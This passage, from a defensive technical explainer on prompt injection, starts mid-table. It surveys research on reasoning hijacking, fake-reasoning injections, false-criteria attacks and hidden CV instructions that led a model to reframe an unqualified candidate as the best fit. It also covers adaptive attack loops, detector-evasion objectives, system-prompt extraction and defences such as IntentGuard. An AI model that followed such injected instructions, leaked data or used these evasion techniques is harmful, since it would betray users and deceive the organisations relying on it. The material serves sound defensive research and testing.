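| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 0.29% (6) |
| Graphical interface: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 6.21% (9) |
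| | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.39% (1) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 6.04% (7) |

In the browser, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded nearly twice as often with reasoning as without it. In the coding test, the model resisted attacks much better with reasoning. Attempts on the same scenario are not independent, so counting the scenarios in which an attack succeeded is a safer comparison. Those counts were 81 with reasoning and 60 without in the browser, and 23 with and 38 without in coding. Luck alone would rarely produce gaps that large, so reasoning seems to have had opposite effects in the two settings. Anthropic does not explain why.

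One possible cause is that a model can abandon a correct verdict as it reasons further. Shah and colleagues cite jailbreak research in which models recognised a request as harmful early in their reasoning and then gradually reframed it as harmless. Nobody has shown that this happened in Anthropic's browser test.

For Opus 5, the browser difference of 11 scenarios against 15 is small enough to be chance. The success rate was lower with reasoning in four of the table's nine pairs and higher in five. The choice of model mattered much more. With reasoning on, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the browser success rate from 31.5% to 3.70%.

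Anthropic's safeguards nearly eliminated browser hijacking for Opus 4.8. The model's May 2026 system card reported a hijacking rate of 0.5% with safeguards and reasoning, and zero with safeguards but no reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

The mailbox assistant reads strangers' text, like a browser agent, and makes tool calls, like a coding agent, so its operator can't tell from these figures whether it is safer with reasoning on or off. The operator may want reasoning anyway because it improves the summaries, but should try the same test emails with it on and off, and should not count it as an extra layer of defence until it has lowered the attack success rate on those emails.

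A success rate doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, and the remedy depends on that. The model may fail to detect the injected instruction, mistake it for a legitimate one, adopt the attacker's criteria, or give its warning only after it has acted.

### The instruction goes unnoticed

If a model mistakes an injected instruction for its own idea while reasoning, it sees no outside instruction to check against the user's request. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) studied injected text that imitates a model's reasoning. A model seems to infer who wrote a passage partly from its style, so it may treat an imitation as a conclusion it has already reached.

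Researchers tested agents built on two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, in a simulated network. Each agent had to summarise an ordinary business document that contained a malicious task, either to open a connection that would send secrets out of the machine or to plant a backdoor in some code. They did 1,200 runs, 50 for each combination of model, task and wording. A reviewer read every transcript and counted an attack as successful only if the agent had finished the whole malicious task.

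When the document stated the task as a plain instruction, the attack failed in all 400 runs. When it presented the task in the style of a model's reasoning, the success rate reached 50% on MiniMax-M2.5 and 16% on GLM-5.2. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that style may not explain the whole difference, since the imitated reasoning also contained a plan for carrying out the task.

The agents nearly always warned the user about the plain instruction but in most runs did not mention the imitation. In the condition where 16% of attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded, none of the 50 final replies mentioned the injection, even though the attack failed in 84% of runs. The agent may have noticed the text in those runs and ignored it, so its silence does not prove that it missed the injection. Either way, a user who read only the final reply would not learn that the document was hostile.

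Filtering out imitations of the markers around a model's reasoning lowered the attack's success rate in most conditions but did not reliably stop it. Training may protect a model better, since GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks of this kind after training against GPT-Red. Success rates on one model are a weak guide to those on another, so an operator should ask whether the developer has tested this kind of attack on the exact model in use.

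### The instruction passes for part of the job

A model can also state an injected instruction clearly in its reasoning and then start following it. Wirth's case study shows this in recruitment. It tested the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen 3 30B, an open-weight model, by asking each to recommend one of three invented candidates for a data-science job in Mannheim. The best candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics, and the worst was a supermarket cashier with a mediocre business degree and no Python experience.

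With clean CVs, both versions chose the linguist, and the reasoning version wrote that the cashier was "clearly unqualified". Wirth then added white text on a white background to the cashier's CV, instructing the model to select him and portray the others badly. Both versions followed the instructions. The standard version falsely claimed that the cashier had Python skills, which a recruiter could check against the CV. The reasoning version wrote "We must reframe Jonas as the best fit" while planning its answer. It then argued that the cashier, as a native German speaker, was the only candidate who could integrate seamlessly in Mannheim, a claim that a recruiter would find harder to disprove.

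In a third test, the hidden text gave absurd instructions, such as presenting a poor grade as a principled rejection of grade inflation. The standard version left the grade out. The reasoning version included it, but also wrote that the candidate's basic SQL had been "reframed as" something grander, which revealed the manipulation. Wirth calls this "meta-cognitive leakage".

These are single examples, and Wirth didn't measure how often either behaviour occurs. They still show that a model can use the ability that helps it reject an injection to carry one out, once it has accepted the injection as part of the job. The reasoning version was able to judge the cashier, since it had identified him as unqualified when his CV contained no injection. Extra reasoning can also make the result more persuasive. If the mailbox assistant accepts an instruction to recommend paying an invoice, it may find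 a plausible business reason to pay it.

### The reasoning adopts the attacker's criteria

An attacker may be able to mislead the model with a false claim instead of an instruction. Suppose the user asks the mailbox assistant to flag invoices that need a second look, and a fraudulent invoice includes the false claim that only invoices from new suppliers need one. The assistant could apply that rule while faithfully following the user's request, and leave the invoice unflagged.

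In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) tested this kind of attack on five language models. The tasks were to detect spam in 1,000 emails, toxic language in 1,000 comments and negative opinions in 2,000 reviews. The attack added a false criterion to each text, along with a fake chain of reasoning that applied it. An attacking model chose criteria that sounded sensible but that the text did not meet. For example, many spam emails contain links, so a rule that spam must contain a link sounds sensible, but it would make a spam email without one seem harmless.

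The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attack changed. On Google's Gemma-3-27B, the rate stayed above 90% in all three tasks, even when the prompt included a warning or a closing reminder. Criteria derived from artificial emails worked as well as those derived from real ones, so the attacker did not need access to the organisation's mail.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model still followed its instructions by adding small extra duties to the system prompt, such as returning the answer in a particular format. Under the criteria attack, Gemma performed three of the four duties 98% of the time and the remaining one 76% of the time, slightly more often than without an attack. Conventional injections pushed every rate below 50%. A monitor that only checked whether the model was still doing the user's task would therefore find little wrong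 during a criteria attack.

Training a model to ignore embedded instructions gave uneven protection. The false-criteria attack succeeded 47% to 59% of the time on models with StruQ training. On SecAlign models, it succeeded for 15.2% of comments, 22.8% of reviews and 55.3% of spam-detection emails. One conventional attack succeeded more often on SecAlign models in two of the three tasks, reaching 84.8% on the emails, so the false-criteria attack was not always the hardest to stop.

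The distinction between supplying criteria and giving orders is also less clear than the paper suggests. The fake reasoning ends by stating the label the attacker wants, and a model might just copy it. Without the fake reasoning, the success rate on undefended Gemma fell to between 45.5% and 58.2%. False criteria alone could still change many verdicts, but much of the effect came from the ready-made conclusion.

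Liu and colleagues did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so we can't tell from their study whether reasoning makes the problem worse. They found that models were more vulnerable on the tasks where they were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 across 15 combinations of model and task. High accuracy on clean mail is no evidence that the mailbox assistant would resist false criteria. The operator can reduce the risk by putting the organisation's real criteria in the system prompt and telling the model to apply no others, but attacks had high success rates despite a warning, which suggests that this is only a partial remedy. For decisions such as paying an invoice, ordinary software should look up the rule in the organisation's own records.

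### The warning comes after the action

Sometimes a model reaches the right conclusion too late. Manus, for example, warned its user about a hostile email only after running the code in it. More reasoning would have helped only if the software had kept the code from running until the model finished reasoning.

The first experiment by Illendula and colleagues found a related problem in models with no tools. They gave three models a database of 150 fictional customers and rules against revealing personal details. In 6,000 direct attacks, the models leaked protected data in 8.6% to 11.7% of runs. Some models' reasoning stated that they were probably under attack and still included the protected data. In about a fifth of the leaks, the data appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

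The operator of the mailbox assistant should therefore treat the model's reasoning as something others may see. If the software stores the reasoning in a log that many staff can read, or passes it to another agent, private data can leak even when the answer is a refusal. Any filter for private data has to scan the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Tracing where each instruction came from

Asking a model whether an instruction is legitimate leaves the decision to the model. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, have it list the instructions it intends to follow, and ordinary software then checks where they came from. Their system, IntentGuard, works as follows:

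1. The software starts the model's reasoning with a sentence that leads it to list every instruction it means to follow.
2. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the software makes it revise the list, in case it has changed its mind along the way.
3. The software compares each listed instruction with overlapping pieces of the input and finds the passages with the most similar wording.
4. If a passage lies in untrusted content, the software either asks the user for confirmation or masks the passage and runs the model again.

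If the mailbox assistant lists "forward the contract", the software will find those words in the stranger's email and not in the user's request. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement of the instruction, so IntentGuard can catch an instruction that the model has wrongly treated as part of its job.

The prompt also contains an invented example of reasoning in which the model changes its mind, decides to follow a malicious instruction and adds it to the list. The example is consistent with IntentGuard's design, which only requires the model to list what it is about to do, not to resist the instruction.

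Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo, adapting the attacks to each defence. The table gives the share of adversarial inputs that succeeded against Qwen3-32B. The detector is the same model, prompted to find and remove injections.

| Attack | No defence | Detector | IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 46.8% | 25.9% | 4.3% |
| Search over possible wordings | 48.2% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
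| Search using the model's gradients | 62.4% | 27.8% | 3.9% |
| Revision by another language model | 72.3% | 65.9% | 9.2% |

In the last of these attacks, the attacking model could read the target's reasoning and try to mislead it. IntentGuard still stopped most attempts. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8.5%.

IntentGuard raised no false alarms on clean tasks, and the agent completed 77.3% of those in AgentDojo with or without it. The lack of false alarms is surprising because IntentGuard should in principle flag the same tasks as MELON, those where the user tells the agent to follow outside instructions. Kang and colleagues say the only secure way to handle such tasks is for the user to mark the outside text as trusted. An operator would want to check how often such tasks come up in real mail.

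The main weakness is that the list can be incomplete. Under the attack with revisions, the model carried out 30.2% of all the instructions in the test and had failed to list about a third of those. This count does not separate the user's instructions from the attacker's, so it is not a rate of missed attacks. But the software cannot trace an instruction that the model follows without listing, so IntentGuard is still a model-side check, even though ordinary software does the tracing. IntentGuard might also miss a false criterion, because a statement about which invoices need checking may not appear on a list of instructions.

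The method adds little computation because the model writes the list and the answer in one run. However, the software has to insert text into the model's reasoning and keep that reasoning from ending early. An operator can do this with an open-weight model, but a developer that sells access to its model may not allow it.

### Training the response before the reasoning starts

Shah and colleagues try to make a reasoning model resist injected instructions before it writes any reasoning. Their method, activation consistency training, adjusts the model's activations, the vectors it computes internally as it reads. SecAlign-style training instead has to use examples of whole answers, which may include thousands of tokens of reasoning.

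The training uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection added. Both end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the input and the start of the model's turn. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h(\text{injected})_{\ell,t} - h_0(\text{clean})_{\ell,t}\right\rVert^2$$

where $h(\text{injected})_{\ell,t}$ is the activation of the model in training at layer $\ell$ and shared token $t$ when it reads the injected prompt, and $h_0(\text{clean})_{\ell,t}$ is the matching activation of a frozen copy that reads the clean one. The loss is zero when the two models are in the same internal state at those tokens. In the mailbox assistant's case, the model would begin its reasoning about a hostile email much as if the injected instruction were not there. A similar term for harmless prompts discourages other changes.

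An experiment on jailbreaks suggests that the training does act before the reasoning. Shah and colleagues replaced the trained models' reasoning with text from an undefended model that had decided to comply with a harmful request. All five models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas models trained on whole answers often followed the substituted reasoning and complied. The researchers did not run this test with injections, but the result is encouraging for cases where an attacker corrupts the reasoning.

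For prompt injection, they used the tasks from the StruQ and SecAlign tests, in which the attacker tries to make the answer begin with a fixed word. They first tried fixed attacks, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate small model to attack each defended and undefended model. For the fixed attacks, the table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded. For the trained attackers, it gives the share of tasks in which at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

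| Model | Fixed attacks: before | Fixed attacks: after | Trained attacker: before | Trained attacker: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 0.2% | 100% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 96.3% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 34.2% | 90.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 39.3% | 100% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 2.0% | 100% | at least 96% |

The method works very well against fixed attacks on three of the models. By contrast, when the researchers applied SecAlign's training to Qwen3-8B, the success rate of these attacks fell only from 63.6% to 56.5%. They caution that SecAlign's developers did not design it for reasoning models.

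The trained attacker did much better, only partly because it had eight attempts instead of one. If every attempt on Qwen3-8B had the same independent chance of success, a 59.3% success rate over eight attempts would imply about 11% per attempt, compared with 0.7% for the fixed attacks. On Gemma, the defence looked nearly perfect against the fixed attacks but almost useless against the trained attacker.

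Even these rates may be too low. On GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed attacks succeeded in 39.3% of attempts, while the trained attacker succeeded in only 37.0% of tasks, even with eight attempts at each. It evidently missed some attacks that work with simple templates, so a better attacker would probably succeed more often.

The training also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 80.3% to 76.8%, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. The method requires access to the model's weights. Shah and colleagues tested it against injection only on single requests, not on agents, which may read hostile text halfway through a task, after several rounds of reasoning and tool calls.

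## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

Fixed attacks almost never worked on some of the models Shah and colleagues trained, but an attacker that could learn often got through. The operator of the mailbox assistant therefore has to test it against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way and got past most of them in over 90% of cases.

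The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some of them had seen the same thing happen in image recognition, where researchers kept publishing defences against doctored images that others then broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that language models are now tested less well than image classifiers were a decade ago. Researchers test most new defences only against a set of old attack texts, or against a general-purpose attack program that nobody has adapted to the defence.

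### Setting the attacker's goal, access and budget

The tester first picks an attack goal that ordinary code can check. For the mailbox assistant, one goal could be to send text from the archive to an outside address, and another could be to put a telephone number the attacker supplied into a summary. A defence can work well against one and badly against the other, so each needs its own test.

The tester then decides what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. One with black-box access can only send inputs and see the output, sometimes with the model's probabilities. The tester should also write down what the attacker knows about the defence. Someone attacking the mailbox assistant can read whatever its suppliers have published, rent the same model and run any openly available detector. In the public competition described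 in *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) sensibly told attackers how each defence worked but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers used for spotlighting and the names of the tools.

The budget covers both attempts and computing power. Nasr and colleagues set it high because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary chips does not offer security comparable to encryption. Testers should report the budget with the result, whatever its size. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to extract secrets from a system prompt that had security rules at its beginning and end. They had only a fragment of the instructions after 25 rounds of ten attacks each, but had the secrets by round 277.

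### Searching for an attack that works

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. For the mailbox assistant, it would run as follows:

1. **Propose.** An attacking model drafts several emails, each meant to make the assistant search the archive and send out what it finds.
2. **Score.** Software runs each email through the complete assistant, with every defence switched on, and rates how close it came.
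3. **Select.** The software keeps the drafts that came closest, plus some that differ from them.
4. **Update.** The attacking model receives those drafts with their results and writes the next batch.

Scoring the attempts is the hard part. If the software records only success or failure, the attacking model has nothing to learn from until its first success, and the search is little better than random. Nasr and colleagues had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and gave the attacking model both the rating and the target's output. When the target had a detector, the attacking model also received the detector's verdict and confidence. The newer *IterInject* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving the attacking model a structured diagnosis of each attempt and using patterns in the failures to improve its stock of starting attacks.

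The loop can run in four ways. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model's weights were also updated, so the model got better at attacking that particular defence. The gradient attack chose tokens using the target's internals. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable on text and used it against only one defence. In the fourth, people wrote the attacks.

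### Adding human testers and checking the results by hand

For the human attack, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for simulated agents in AgentDojo and could watch each agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. Shorter successful injections earned more points.

The search attack and the competition shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. An operator who can't hire hundreds of testers still gains from hiring a few, since people find attacks that the search misses.

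Someone then has to read the successful attacks, because an attacking model learns to get a high score, which it can sometimes do without breaking the defence. Against StruQ, where the goal was to make the target print a certain phrase, the attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This scored highly but didn't show whether the target followed injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to exclude such cases. In the competition, AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes misjudged an attempt, so human judges ruled on appeals.

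Failed attacks are worth examining too, because an attack can fail when the assistant is broken rather than secure. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that almost no attack worked on Phi-3 when it had spotlighting and several emails to read. They suspect that the model could not handle the complicated formatting.

### Measuring what the defence costs

The tester also runs ordinary tasks with no attack in them, to catch a defence that blocks attacks by making the assistant worse at its job. StruQ and SecAlign seemed to barely reduce the quality of answers when their developers compared the trained models with an old OpenAI model. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared them instead with the same Llama model before the defensive training, and found a clear loss. Two equally good models would each win about half the time, but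 the StruQ model won 21.6% of comparisons and the SecAlign model 36.4%. On seven language tasks with known answers, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

The drawback of a detector is its false alarms. Jia and colleagues found that the first PromptGuard wrongly flagged 89% of clean texts on those tasks, even though its AUROC was 0.92.

Measuring the mailbox assistant's false positive rate takes a large sample of clean mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues used 300 synthetic emails, and their best detector flagged none of the clean ones. But a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 clean emails. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean emails without a false alarm, and those emails should come from the organisation's own mail.

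### Twelve defences against strong attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, and their attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against the two designed to stop jailbreaks. The other ten were designed to stop prompt injection, and the table covers seven of those in AgentDojo. Attack figures are the share of scenarios in which the attacker reached the goal, using either AgentDojo's fixed template or the search attack. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

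| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 58.8% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |
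| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 57.7% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise their results for spotlighting and sandwiching as a rise in attack success rate from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% is for Meta-SecAlign with spotlighting, but the fixed template succeeded in only 5% of scenarios on that model without spotlighting. On Gemini, the fixed template worked nearly as often with spotlighting as without it.

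Meta-SecAlign also did badly without any added defence. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. The reinforcement learning attack made StruQ's model print the chosen phrase in every case, mostly by imitating a system prompt. It also got past DataSentinel, the detector that hides a secret string. The successful injections redefined the user's task instead of replacing it. One turned a request to judge a text's sentiment into a request to sort spam, with sentiment as one of the clues.

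PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but an attack still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. On tasks without an attack, the agent completed only about half as many as it did without the defence.

On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios without a description of the defence, because some injections happened to take effect in the real run but not in the second one. Once the attacking model had a description of MELON, it wrote injections with an instruction to ignore them if the task was a summary, as it is in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

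On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, which is still far too high for the mailbox assistant. Nasr and colleagues write in their summary that prompting defences add no robustness, but chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop across 80 scenarios. They do say that results vary a lot between runs of the search. They also expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested.

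The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so someone who tested only with the template would have called the model immune.

### Why successful injections looked like business rules

Many successful injections contained nothing that looked like an attack. Some presented the attacker's goal as a step, such as a notification or an access check, that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Others cited a company policy. In one scenario, the user was rescheduling a meeting, and the injection claimed the firm logged such changes by deleting a certain file. Nasr and colleagues considered none of these techniques wholly new.

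Such an injection gets around several defences because the text of an email can't establish whether the organisation really has the policy it describes. Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, but the model already treats following the false notice as part of that task. A small classifier receives only the text, and real organisations send out similar notices, so it could catch the false one only by flagging many genuine ones.

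Suppose a supplier's email tells the mailbox assistant that the firm's new payment policy requires every invoice query to be sent to a named auditor, along with the earlier correspondence. A new employee might well comply, while a more experienced one would check the policy or ask who the auditor was. The assistant can do the same only if it has a trustworthy list of policies to consult, and in that case the list, rather than the assistant's own judgement, stops the attack.

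Participants in the competition that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran found the same approach. One winning email read like a note from a stressed colleague who needed a confirmation sent quickly and promised pizza and beer in return.

### Earlier tests with access to the model's weights

The 2025 results had a precedent seven months earlier, when Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) beat eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 scenarios and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence, a higher rate than ordinary injections achieved against the same model with no defence.

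To get past a detector, Zhan and colleagues optimised a string of tokens for two purposes at once. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$$

where the first term is small when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, the second is small when the detector is likely to label the text clean, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. On the Vicuna agent, Protect AI's classifier had caught 61% of the original attacks and caught 1% of the optimised ones. Another defence had a model paraphrase incoming text to break up such strings. Zhan and colleagues beat it by adding a second string that made the paraphrasing model write out the first.

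A string optimised against one defence usually worked less well on others, so tests that reuse an attack from another paper tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. The attacks also succeeded less often when they required more steps. When a single tool call was enough to do harm, they succeeded on average in 90% of cases on Vicuna and 87% on Llama. When the agent had to find private data and then send it out, as it would to leak the mailbox archive, the averages were 68% and 57%. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defences or measure performance on clean tasks.

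Jia and colleagues repeated the exercise on trained models and detectors, using many injected tasks instead of StruQ's single phrase. The adaptive attack tried to get around the filter that removes reserved delimiters by using the ordinary tokens whose vectors were closest to the delimiters' vectors. It then optimised a string with GCG. The table gives the average score on the attacker's task, where 1 means the model always did what the attacker wanted.

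| Model | Language tasks: standard GCG | Language tasks: adapted GCG | Exam questions: standard GCG | Exam questions: adapted GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

These figures come from only 50 language tasks and 25 exam questions, but they fit other results on StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* reports a success rate of about 60% for GCG, close to what Chen and colleagues found in their own tests. SecAlign resisted better, by a margin that depended heavily on the task.

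Attention Tracker, a detector that measures how strongly a model attends to the user's instruction, missed none of the ordinary attacks on the language tasks. When Jia and colleagues optimised the injected text to evade it, the detector missed between 66% and 96% of the attacks. Every injection that got past the detector also made the model do the attacker's task.

### An email assistant attacked by 839 people

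Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition is much closer to the case of a stranger writing to the mailbox assistant than white-box attacks on small models are. Its 839 participants sent 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant send a message with exactly the right recipient and content. Participants could not see what the assistant wrote, but they learned which of these stages each email had passed.

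Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded, but this rate is a poor measure of security because it counts every failed draft by a team that later got through. Abdelnabi and colleagues also report the share of teams that eventually beat a defence they had tried. At the hardest level, the attacker had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email. With GPT-4o mini as the acting model, 60% of teams got past Microsoft's commercial classifier, 53% got past spotlighting and 44% got past TaskTracker, a detector that compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text. Only 32% got past a large model acting as judge, and 17% got past all four defences combined.

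On average across all levels, a team that eventually succeeded made 89 failed submissions against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. Some teams made far fewer, and others made thousands.

The judge's results show why a test needs live attackers. When the organisers later ran it on all the first-phase emails that had triggered the sending tool, it caught 99.4% of them. Yet nearly a third of the teams that faced it at the hardest level had got an email past it, because a team needs only one that the judge misses.

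The competition also produced the best evidence for model-side checks. Emails that escaped detection made the assistant call the sending tool in about 4% of cases, compared with about 19% for emails that a detector caught. Attackers had to tone down their instructions to get past the detector, and the toned-down versions often failed to trigger the tool call.

In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat GPT-4o mini with all the defences switched on. That is a success against people who were trying hard, but the second phase was shorter and drew about a quarter as many submissions. The organisers also changed so many things at once that they can't say which changes helped.

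### Nine configurations and one filter

Deep and colleagues tested how long defences last. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets, and a second copy of the model tried to extract them by messaging the first directly, in up to 500 rounds of ten attacks. They tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in all. The table shows the round in which each single defence suffered a serious leak.

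| Defence | Round of the serious leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching and a model that screens inputs | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated ranking of instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter in application code | None in 500 rounds |

A defence would leak nothing, or only a few harmless phrases, for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then leak its secrets in a single round. An operator watching for a gradual decline would have had no warning.

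The output filter was ordinary software that blocked any response containing a string from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on configurations with the filter, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would add up to 30,000.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the software that scored the attacks looked for leaks the same way the filter did, by searching for exact strings. The filter would therefore block any response that would have counted as a leak. If the model had spelled a secret out letter by letter or encoded it in Base64, the secret would have got past the filter and the score would still have been zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing and that the paper recommends.

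Every defence that relied on the model broke, but one configuration leaked only small parts of its instructions and, by the study's scoring, no secrets. It combined all the defences except the output filter. In 5,000 attacks it leaked 23 times, and the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scored 0.30.

The advantage of an exact-match filter is that its owner can state precisely what it blocks. It suits a password, which is a known string. It would protect the mailbox archive much less well, because the archive contains millions of sentences that an assistant could reword.

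### Were the attackers given too much?

A stranger who emails the mailbox assistant doesn't see a detector's confidence score or the agent's reasoning. At best, the stranger might get a reply or notice that an image in the email has loaded. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers far more information, and Zhan and colleagues gave theirs the model weights, so the success rates in those studies don't predict how many of the mailbox assistant's ten daily injections will work.

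But an attacker can do most of the adapting away from the victim's system. Anyone can buy an account for a commercial assistant, test emails on it in private and send the victim only the one that works. This may take few attempts, since the median successful search in the AgentDojo tests took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Attacks also carry over between models. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails that participants had written for Phi-3 and GPT-4o mini, and 47% of them worked on GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI released after the competition.

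This reply is strongest for products that many organisations use in the same form. An assistant built for one organisation is harder to copy, because an outsider doesn't know its prompt, tools or thresholds. Its operator could test the defence twice, first against an attacker who knows everything and then against one who knows only what an outsider could find out. If the defence holds only in the second test, it depends on secrets that a former employee or a leaked configuration file could reveal.

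A better objection is that the models are old. Vicuna-7B was already old when Zhan and colleagues tested it, and developers have since trained newer models specifically against injection. Newer models resisted better in the LLMail-Inject replays, where GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting followed the instructions in 22.8% of the emails and GPT-4o followed them in 58%. Abdelnabi and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked in the competition. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

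Even so, nobody revised those 500 emails after seeing them fail. Attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in older benchmarks, but it then obeyed more than a fifth of the competition's emails. Deep and colleagues tried their adaptive attacker on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no defence beyond the models' own training. GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude's worst leak, a single response containing all three, came after 300 rounds. Since each model attacked a copy of itself, Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

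None of these studies tested GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The low attack rates reported for those two models come from their developers' own tests.

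## Reading the attack rates that developers publish

Anyone choosing a model for the mailbox assistant can find three published attack rates between 3% and 4%, but they come from tests that had little else in common. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963. VentureBeat describes that score as the inverse of an attack success rate, so about 3.7% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic reports that a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's next model, succeeded 3.1% of the time. It also reports that attacks on its own Claude Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.70% of the time.

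| | GPT-5.5: 3.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.1% | Opus 5: 3.70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Connectors, which link the model to outside services | Tool use, coding and graphical interfaces | Browser |
| Attacks | Already known to OpenAI | A fixed set, chosen because they worked on several models | Written by professional testers |
| Attempts | One overall score | One, with a separate figure for fifteen | Ten per scenario |
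| Who published the figure | OpenAI | Anthropic, a competitor | Anthropic |

The safeguards may also have differed. Anthropic measured the 3.70% attack rate with its added protections switched off, but it tested GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's public service, which may include protections of its own.

An attack rate also depends on what is counted. The attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, but at least one of the ten attempts worked in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios (8.5%). The first figure is closer to the risk from one hostile email, and the second to what a persistent attacker can achieve. Developers sometimes publish only one of these figures. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in the Chrome browser with safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts at each environment, but the 1.4% is a share of the attacks that the model encountered, so it doesn't show in how many environments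 at least one attack worked.

### Which test gave Opus 4.5 its 63.0%

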